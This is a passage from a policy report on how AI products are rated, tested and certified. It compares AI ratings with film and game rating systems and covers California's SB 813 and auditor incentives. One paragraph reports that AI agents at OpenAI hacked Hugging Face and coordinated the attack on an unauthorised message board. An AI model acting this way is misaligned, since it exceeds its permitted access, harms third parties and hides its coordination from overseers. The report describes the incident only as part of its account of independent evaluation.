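| Music (US) | The record company | Individual shops | None | Teenagers could often buy labelled CDs |
| Television (US) | The network or producer | Parents, using the V-chip | None | Spot checks change about two ratings a year |
| Cinema films (Britain) | BBFC | Cinemas and councils | Loss of the cinema's licence | Councils rarely overrule the board |
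| Films on disc (Britain) | BBFC | BBFC, by refusing to classify | Prosecution | *Straw Dogs* was off sale until 2002 |

The evidence is strongest for the importance of gatekeepers. The comics association kept its staff and its seal to the end, but lost its power once publishers had another way to reach readers. Seven systems are too few to isolate one cause, and comics publishers also had another reason to leave because their readers were getting older. But the shops' reaction to *San Andreas* and the console makers' refusal of *Manhunt 2* also suggest that gatekeepers matter.

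A gatekeeper also needs a reason to refuse a product. Wholesalers in the 1950s feared angry parents and lost little by dropping a horror comic. Apple and Google take a share of what players spend on loot boxes, so they lose money when they remove a popular game. App stores would have the same conflict of interest if they acted as gatekeepers for AI.

Self-assessment can work for large numbers of products, but the loot-box studies suggest that it needs someone outside the company to look for errors and someone with the power to punish companies for them. Xiao looked for errors largely on his own, and nobody punished the companies that broke Ukie's principles.

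## Organisations that already rate AI systems

Xiao identified games with missing loot-box labels by playing them himself, as any customer could. Several organisations now check AI systems from outside in a similar way and publish grades or risk levels. None of them can stop a developer from releasing a product.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents. It began assessing AI products in 2024, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI products need a key benchmark*. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to do this work on a larger scale, with a budget of $20 million a year, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*.

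The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how researchers test an AI product. They ask the company that makes it for information but go ahead whether or not the company replies. They list every feature a child would come across and write a test plan for that product. Then they pose as teenagers, some curious, some vulnerable and some provocative. Where they can, they use accounts registered to minors, with the child protections switched on. They often repeat a prompt because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

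They judge the results against eight principles, such as keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. They look especially hard at five severe harms, which the institute calls Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, disordered eating, and encouraging delusions. To pass, a chatbot must currently recognise at least 95 percent of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

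Each principle gets one of five risk levels, from Minimal to Unacceptable, and so does the product as a whole. The researchers consider how bad each harm they found would be and how likely it is. The table gives the result for three of the institute's five degrees of likelihood.

| How bad the harm would be | Risk if it is unlikely | Risk if it is occasional | Risk if it is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
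| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Low |
| Limited | Minimal | Low | Moderate |
| Considerable | Low | Moderate | High |
| Significant | Moderate | High | Unacceptable |
| Severe | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The institute does not average the eight principles, because a chatbot's skill at homework could then offset its mishandling of a suicidal child. It is also stricter about failures in products that millions of children use, and about features that families cannot switch off. The researchers use the table as a guide but settle the final rating by judgement, as CARA's raters do. However, they judge harm to children, while CARA's raters predict what parents would think.

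Before publishing, the institute shows its findings to the company, which can point out factual errors but cannot edit the report.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, a set of features and protections that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, so it could run the same prompts again after the launch and compare the results. It tested more than 4,000 prompts.

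In October the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an Unacceptable Risk for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, as OpenAI had promised. But it failed to refer users in crisis for help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have, and it fell below the 95 percent threshold on three of the five Red Lines. The institute found only moderate risk in fairness and trustworthiness, but this could not improve the overall rating.

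The parental alerts failed too. Testers wrote about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with several weeks of such conversations. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

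OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain the missing alerts on new accounts, though parents would want to know if alerts take time to start working. It explains the missed crisis referrals less well, since the institute had confirmed that its accounts were in the teen mode, and it does not explain the accounts registered to adults.

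The Youth AI Safety Institute also lists xAI's Grok and the AI answers in Google Search as unacceptable, and Anthropic's Claude as a moderate risk. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Meta AI as unacceptable, and ChatGPT 5 and two versions of Google's Gemini, one of them for children under 13, as high risk.

Some of these ratings have worsened. Samaa TV reported that Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and Claude a minimal one in earlier reviews. The products may have become riskier, or the testers may have become more demanding or better at finding faults. The label does not show parents which of these happened, and they have the same difficulty with ratings creep in films.

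### Crash tests and industry boards

The institute says it models its work on car crash tests. A crash tester chooses which cars to test, and the manufacturer cannot keep a bad result from the public. An industry board such as CARA, by contrast, rates only what producers submit, and a producer who dislikes the rating can release the film without it. Insurers, who save money when cars are safer, pay for one well-known US crash tester, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

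The Youth AI Safety Institute also chooses what to test and publishes its ratings without the maker's consent. A chatbot may therefore be unrated because the institute has not tested it yet, whereas a film is usually unrated because its producer chose not to have it rated.

Because the institute is independent, it can't control what OpenAI does after a rating. A contract binds film distributors to CARA's rules, but OpenAI has no such contract with the institute, so it can advertise ChatGPT for Teens without mentioning the rating and change the product whenever it likes.

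Bruce Reed, head of AI at Common Sense Media, told Hendrix that the AI industry cannot set the standard for children's safety itself because people do not trust it to, and "they're not good at it either". Film ratings are a partial counterexample, since the industry runs them and most parents call them accurate. But the studios achieved this by asking parents what they thought and keeping to a narrow question that parents could answer, such as whether a swear word suits a 13-year-old. Few parents could say how often a chatbot recognises a child in crisis.

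Reed also argued that carmakers learned from crash tests that safety helps sell cars. Ratings can have this effect only if buyers can choose a safer product. When the institute rated Google Search's AI answers unacceptable in July, Common Sense Media (2026) noted that schools and parents could not turn them off. A parent who accepted the rating would have to find the child another search engine.

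### Funding and a campaign with OpenAI

According to Common Sense Media (2026), the institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy investors. The institute says it alone controls its standards and results, and it bars its funders' current employees from serving as advisers. Even so, unlike the insurers that fund car safety ratings, who do not make cars, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help pay for ratings that cover Anthropic's and OpenAI's own chatbots.

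Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, has also campaigned alongside OpenAI. OpenAI's lobbyists had earlier fought a California bill on children's chatbots that Common Sense Media co-sponsored, and the governor vetoed it in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each then planned its own ballot measure. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have barred children from some AI systems, CalMatters (2026) reported.

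On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their two proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages and give parents more control. It would also have required independent audits of chatbots, with the results going to the state attorney general, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

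Other campaigners objected that OpenAI was helping to write the rules for its own product. By 12 February OpenAI had decided not to go ahead with the measure. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with another group, Encode AI. In March a coalition urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation in the coalition, said the measure would have limited families' ability to sue.

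Nine months after the joint announcement, the institute gave OpenAI's product for teenagers its worst rating, which is good evidence that neither the funding nor the alliance made it lenient towards OpenAI. Claude's milder rating is weak evidence of favouritism towards Anthropic, since it was stricter than Claude's earlier one. Funders could still influence which products the institute tests or which questions it asks, which outsiders would find much harder to detect than an overly lenient rating.

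Reed said the institute itself would not lobby. But Common Sense Media's *AI is here. And growing up looks different now* promotes the organisation's ratings and political campaigns on the same page, so a company that gets a poor rating can easily portray the rating as part of a campaign.

### Grades for whole companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies instead of products. It sends seven outside experts, all volunteers, a file of evidence on each company, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The experts give each company a letter grade in each area they know about. The institute averages the grades for each area, then averages the six results to get an overall grade. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two areas from the fourth edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026.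 "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for extreme risks from future AI.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
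| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

Averaging lets a company's openness make up for weak plans for extreme risks, a kind of offsetting the Youth AI Safety Institute doesn't allow. If the worst area decided the grade, Anthropic would get a D+. The letter grades also make some small differences look larger. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in this edition, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

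The experts rely mainly on what companies publish. The institute also sends each company a survey, which five of the nine answered this time. It acknowledges that it cannot check the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also cannot always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. For example, outsiders cannot see how well a company protects its models from theft, so the institute does not grade that directly.

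The rater's own views also affect the ratings. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which had opposed OpenAI's ballot measure a few months earlier. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and Revanur has no obvious financial one. But an expert who has campaigned against a company may find it hard to grade it neutrally.

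SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks companies' plans for managing severe risks. The index uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for the same topic, although the index's own experts do the grading. Poor grades from both organisations are therefore weaker confirmation that a plan is poor than two separate investigations would be.

### Grading by machine

MLCommons, a consortium whose members include large technology companies, runs a benchmark called AILuminate, which is the closest of these ratings to self-regulation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the first full version, describes the benchmark as an industry standard developed through an open process.

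MLCommons sends a chatbot a set of prompts and records its responses. Other AI models decide which responses break a written standard, so no person has to read them. The share of responses that break the standard determines the grade, which ranges from Poor to Excellent. Each chatbot gets one grade overall and one for each type of hazard. MLCommons publishes the grades for English and French, and is developing versions for Chinese and Hindi. A separate test, still in draft, measures how much worse a system does when users try to trick it into breaking its rules.

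AILuminate generally grades a system by comparing it with two reference systems. If a chatbot gives bad answers to 1 percent of the prompts and the reference systems do so for 2 percent, the chatbot looks good. If MLCommons later switched to reference systems that failed only 0.5 percent of the time, the same chatbot would look poor. Changing the reference systems keeps the grades up to date as the technology improves, but a parent or company could easily misread the difference between an old grade and a new one.

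Chatbots increasingly carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In December 2026 a new independent tracker compared how leading models behave when they act on their own as agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the models differed widely and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

### Testing by agreement with developers

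Outside raters mostly see what customers see. Some evaluators get more access by agreement with the developer. They include the American nonprofit METR, Britain's AI Security Institute and the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These agreements may let them test a model before release or read internal records after something goes wrong. They publish their findings, usually without a grade.

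The two government bodies do not need developers' money, but they do need their cooperation, and a government can press for it. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to selected partners at the government's request so that officials could assess it. The public release followed on 9 July. Developers may call such testing voluntary, but they know the government could restrict their models if they refuse.

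Official tests can also be hard to check. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it. Developers may learn what the government expects, but the public cannot tell whether the standard is strict or whether officials apply it equally.

METR's largest problem is its dependence on developers. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board.

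The investigators needed AI for their work and used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI provided the credits free and that the model they used came from the same family as the attackers. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned this could weaken their inquiry. A related model might share the attackers' blind spots or excuse what they did.

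OpenAI's help also made the inquiry possible, and the result embarrassed the company. The greater danger is to the next inquiry, because OpenAI can turn METR away, and METR knows this when it decides how to word its findings. A studio that belongs to the MPA, by contrast, must submit its next film to CARA even if the last rating was harsh.

AI evaluators also often need someone at the company that built the system to explain what to look for, whereas CARA's raters can watch the whole film and need no help from the studio.

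If a developer dismissed an employee for telling an evaluator too much, both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still reveal something the company has good reason to keep secret. Outsiders could not judge the dismissal without knowing what the employee had shared. Whoever was right, other employees might become more careful about what they told the evaluator.

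One modest remedy is to publish evaluators' ties to developers. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies in its survey whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance links to them, or depend on them for business. The same questions will matter for the private verifiers that California's legislature wants the state to recognise by 2028.

### Have poor grades changed anything?

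There is little evidence that a poor grade alone has changed an AI product. The clearest case is Google's Gemini, which Common Sense Media rated high risk for children. Google disputed some of the findings but admitted that some responses "weren't working as intended" and added safeguards, according to Samaa TV. Common Sense Media (2025) found in November that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, though they still missed other signs of mental illness. The group's earlier ratings may have prompted those improvements, but the companies also faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

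The Future of Life Institute says the AI Safety Index aims to create "reputational pressure". It has had some effect on what companies disclose. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that five companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. But xAI did not answer in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the four highest-ranked companies had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Keeping those promises would have been much harder than answering a survey.

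Ratings reach people who buy AI products or make policy. The California School Boards Association passed on the warning about Google's AI answers in *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search*, but there is no sign that any district changed the products it used. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The suits came soon after the rating of ChatGPT for Teens, but they followed the model of an earlier case against Meta, and there is no evidence that the rating prompted them.

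*Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon removed most children's toys with AI chatbots from its website around the start of December 2026 and said that brands must now get approval before selling them. The consumer group PIRG had just found toys that discussed sex and told children where to find knives. NBC News got a plush cat to describe gang rape and executions in detail, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). More than 150 organisations and experts then wrote to Amazon and eBay.

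Earlier bad test results had not been enough to make Amazon act. PIRG had found similar faults in 2025, and Common Sense Media had warned parents about AI toys in January 2026, yet Amazon was still selling them in November. By then the Christmas shopping season had begun, and Walmart and Macy's had made similar moves about two weeks before Amazon, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* notes that California was also about to ban the sale of such toys for four years. The tests gave campaigners their evidence, but it is impossible to say how much each of these pressures contributed to Amazon's decision.

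Amazon could also afford to act because, like the wholesalers who dropped horror comics in the 1950s, it had plenty of other things to sell. It kept selling AI companions for adults, and eBay had not taken the same step on toys by early December. A poor rating for ChatGPT is much harder to enforce this way, because even if Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, teenagers could still use it on OpenAI's website.

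## Voluntary certification of AI systems: proposals and incentives

Since app stores cannot enforce a rating by themselves, a voluntary scheme for AI needs another way to persuade developers to join. The main American proposals have offered a better reputation or protection from lawsuits. California's legislature considered such protection, dropped nearly all of it, and in 2026 passed a scheme that developers have little reason to use.

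### Frazier's proposal

Kevin Frazier proposed a certification scheme in a ProMarket essay in late 2025, after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill on children's chatbots. Developers would submit their systems to an independent body, which would test them against public criteria and award labels such as "child-safe", "mental-health appropriate" or "financial-advisory". Developers could decline, but he expects parents to favour products with a label. He also thinks a single national scheme would suit small companies better than different rules in each state, since the average startup has about $55,000 a month to spend.

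Frazier leaves open who would write the criteria. A body of experts could do it, like the International Electrotechnical Commission, or a coalition of companies, like the one that sets security rules for card payments. In either case, the governing council would include large and small developers, state regulators, consumer advocates, academics and civil society groups, serving short, staggered terms. He models the council on the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides its votes among industry, environmental and community members and requires all three groups to agree. At CARA, by contrast, the heads of two trade bodies can change the rules by themselves.

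Under Frazier's proposal, state attorneys general would enforce the labels. They can already sue companies for deceptive claims, and Frazier cites a Texas case in which the attorney general reached a settlement with an AI company after investigating whether its product was as accurate as it claimed. They would pursue developers who faked or misdescribed a rating, and check that the rating body tested products properly. They would need money to hire engineers and data scientists. Much like the MPA's trademark, this enforcement could stop a developer from using a label it had not earned, but could not make a developer apply for one.

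Frazier credits the MPA's success to "public accountability" and concern for its members' reputations rather than to government coercion. He is right that the studios cared about their reputations. But CARA's secrecy allows little public accountability, and the threat of state and local laws helped Valenti win the industry's support. Frazier also leaves out the most important reason, the cinemas' refusal to show unrated films. He mentions cinemas only as enforcers of local prohibitions before the ratings began.

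Frazier considers gatekeeping a danger, and wants a broad council partly to prevent the rating body from doing it. A rater controlled by a few large companies could shut out their rivals. But if no business insists on the label, it may have as little effect as the music industry's Parental Advisory label had in most shops. The card payment rules that Frazier mentions work largely because banks and card companies can penalise a shop that breaks them, or stop it from taking cards.

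### How SB 813 lost its legal benefit

California's SB 813, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney and sponsored by the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, originally offered a much stronger incentive. Under the March 2025 draft, the state's attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have protected the companies responsible from paying damages unless they had acted intentionally.

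The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813* (2025), called this protection "near total immunity". In its example, a company puts certified self-driving software on the road despite noticing serious faults, and a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have won damages from the company or the software's developer. McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and later versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), reduced it further.

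| Version | Who would choose the assessors | What a developer would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | A presumption that it took due care, which the injured person could rebut |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Nothing |
| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The court may consider the audit, but it does not settle the case |

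Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was also looking for lawmakers outside California to introduce bills that would offer some legal immunity in exchange for certification.

### What the signed law does

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them.

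California therefore vouches for the assessor, not the AI system. The law creates no certificate or mark, and sets no standard for a system to pass. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. Under the June draft, the commission would have written two levels of standard, one for complying with state law and a stricter one for developers who went beyond it. Without these shared standards, two IVOs could test the same chatbot in different ways, and a buyer could not compare the results. Some common tests may still emerge, because the agency must set up standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

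The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for recognising IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. Stan reported that the agency must certify the IVOs themselves by then, but the statute sets no date for recognising the first one.

An IVO may charge the developer it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must also not depend on the developer for its operations or management. That rule could be difficult to apply, because an IVO that needed a developer's models for its work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, would depend on the developer in practice even if it charged a normal fee.

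Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding or governance. The law does not require it to publish its findings about any AI system.

No developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). If one does and is later sued, the court can consider the fact that the audit took place. This may add very little, because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025. An audit could even help the injured person if it found a fault that the developer then ignored.

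### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, it bars anyone from selling or carrying out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with California law unless they have joined a public register. Registration is a licence for the auditor, but it is easy to get, as applicants mainly have to describe their methods and pay a fee.

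The rules on independence are stricter. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have a financial interest or relationship likely to impair their independence
- check systems they helped to design or run
- look for a job with the company during the audit
- assign someone who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months.

Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped this ban, so an auditor may still hope for a job there.

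Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. Auditors must give the company a report that lists any faults and anything they could not check, but the company doesn't have to publish it.

Two new California laws set rules for AI auditors but do not require developers in general to hire them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, found that none of the state's many bills to require independent AI audits had yet become law. Legislators had removed the audit requirement from some, including one on frontier models. Two bills that would require annual audits of companion chatbots were still pending. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no agreed standards. The new laws partly address that objection, which could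 make an audit requirement easier to pass later.

### Other states

Illinois has already passed a law requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor the necessary records and publish a summary of the findings. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

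The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, whose requirements include writing and following a plan for catastrophic risks. A developer with a modest plan could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious plan. The audit is compulsory, but the developer does not need a good result before releasing a model, so the audit is not a licence.

Other states are at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of IVOs, including whether the state could license them, and set a deadline of 1 November 2026. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Ohio has a bill on IVOs, and Connecticut has a pilot programme. A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office accredit verifiers and review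 its rules for them every year.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters argue that outsiders must check what developers say about their models, and that legislators work too slowly to write the tests. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the California Assembly that technical rules in a statute could become obsolete before they took effect. A writer from Fathom complained in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

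Fathom has a stake in the certification it supports. In 2025 it told Senate staff that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as certifiers. The final law allows many kinds of organisation to apply, but the early candidates may still help shape the criteria the agency uses to judge them.

Industry groups and consumer groups both opposed the 2025 draft. The consumer groups objected mainly to the immunity, and the legislature removed it. The California Chamber of Commerce later objected that a seven-member commission could not know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and the legislature dropped the commission too.

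TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that states would adopt conflicting ideas of best practice. This objection is weaker when compliance is voluntary, though a company that wanted recognition in several states might still have to pay for several assessments.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or protect companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. California's signed law leaves this problem largely unsolved, because IVOs will propose their own measures and the developers who pay them can choose an IVO whose measures suit their product.

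### Who could refuse an unassessed system?

A cinema could refuse an unrated film without losing much, and the film's producer had few other ways to reach an audience. Most of the businesses and institutions that might refuse uncertified AI systems would lose more by doing so or are easier for developers to bypass.

Apple and Google base the age ratings in their app stores on developers' answers about their apps, and they do not generally require an independent test of how a chatbot behaves. They could add such a test, but it would not cover websites or business software that connects directly to a model. Google would also be judging competitors of its own chatbot, Gemini.

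The cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computing power that many AI developers need. None of them publicly requires an independent safety certificate from every developer it serves. They could enforce certification more effectively than the app stores, because running a large model without a data centre is very difficult. But all three have invested heavily in AI developers, so a strict certification requirement could hurt their own investments. It also wouldn't cover developers with their own data centres, such as Meta and xAI, or open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

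Companies that buy AI systems may ask for independent testing, as CIO Dive notes, but they don't have to. Large companies often want an auditor's report on a software supplier's data security. Some suppliers also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers the supplier's procedures and doesn't show that a particular model is safe. Chatbots sold directly to the public don't go through these checks.

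Governments are probably the most promising gatekeepers for AI certification, because they buy a lot of software and can demand a certificate in a contract without passing a licensing law. US federal agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed a security review under the FedRAMP programme, which relies heavily on private assessors. StateScoop reports that California now requires AI companies seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, though that is not the same as requiring an independent assessment. Contract requirements would not affect a company with no government customers.

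School districts can keep a chatbot off their own devices and often ask how a product handles pupils' data, but they have no common rule requiring a safety assessment. Even if they adopted one, pupils could still use an unassessed chatbot on their phones.

Insurers have a direct interest in safety because they pay for harm. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let them exclude claims about generative AI from general business insurance, so they can avoid the risk without assessing it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has instead linked insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. Developers can avoid insurers' requirements if they can pay their own claims or are willing to go without cover. A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance would make insurers much stronger gatekeepers.

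A court normally acts only after someone has been harmed, and it doesn't check whether a product was certified before it went on sale. But the threat of damages gives developers a reason to test their systems. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The proposal would make an assessment more valuable, provided the assessment found real faults or carried weight in court. Developers with no money or no presence in the United States would still be hard to sue.

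### When certification pays

A developer faces the same choice as a film producer. Certification pays if the developer would lose more in sales without a certificate than it would spend on the fee and changes to the product. The table compares these amounts for three products over one year, using invented figures.

| Product | Income if certified | Income if not | Fee and changes | Effect of certifying |
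|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software sold to public agencies | $20 million | $8 million | $1 million | Gains $11 million |
| Companion chatbot on its own website | $20 million | $19.5 million | $3 million | Loses $2.5 million |
| Frontier model | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $60 million | Gains $40 million |

The hiring company should get the certificate because most of its customers insist on one. Hardly any of the chatbot company's users would leave over the lack of a certificate, so it should not apply unless going without one would cost it more than $3 million, or 15 percent of its income. A chatbot that lonely teenagers use may need assessment more than the hiring software does, but its developer has much less reason to pay for it.

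The frontier developer's decision depends on how long the assessment takes. If the new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day and the assessment delays its release by two weeks, the developer loses another $70 million. Certification then leaves it $30 million worse off. Film producers can usually plan for the rating before they set a release date, while AI developers race each other to release new models.

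Protection from lawsuits is a further benefit. Suppose the chatbot company expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. If the March 2025 draft of SB 813 had saved it $9 million of that, the company would have gained a net $6.5 million from certification. If an audit under the signed law saved it $1 million, the company would lose a net $1.5 million by getting audited.

Immunity would therefore have been an effective incentive, but injured users would have lost $9 million in damages. Immunity could be worthwhile only if certification prevented enough injuries to outweigh that loss. Government purchasing rules can also make certification profitable, without limiting people's right to sue.

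### Choosing one's own assessor

Film producers have only CARA, but California sets no limit on the number of IVOs, and developers can choose among them. The Senate staff analysis of SB 813 warned that certifiers competing for clients could lower their standards in a "race to the bottom".

Shopping around can make certificates less reliable even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe system. If a developer hires three assessors and publishes only the best result, the chance of an undeserved pass rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The chance would be lower if assessors tended to make the same mistakes. Requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commissioned would largely solve this problem, but neither California law requires this.

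Competition can also push assessors to be more lenient, because strict ones lose clients. Credit ratings are a well-known example. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis banks did the same for securities made from home loans. The U.S. Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

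The collapse in house prices explains part of that failure, since an honest agency could also have failed to predict it. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn provide a better test of the effects of competition in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch, a third agency, won more business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted company defaults less accurately.

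Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers studied 473 factories for two years. About half kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

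- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment for its audits.

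The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect their findings, because the factories under the new system were chosen at random. It can't show how much each change contributed. The regulator could also punish or close factories, which gave them a reason to respond to honest audits. An AI developer could ignore a voluntary assessment, and a chatbot test would be harder for a second team to repeat than a smoke measurement.

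SB 813 bans payments that depend on the result, but it still lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An independent verification organization (IVO) that fails a developer still gets its fee, but may not get the developer's next contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

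A single AI rater could become slow or expensive, and developers it treated unfairly would have nowhere else to go. Independent film-makers have made this complaint about CARA. A central body could instead approve several assessors and assign one to each developer at random. That would keep a range of expertise while preventing developers from choosing a lenient assessor.

### Powers to keep a model off the market

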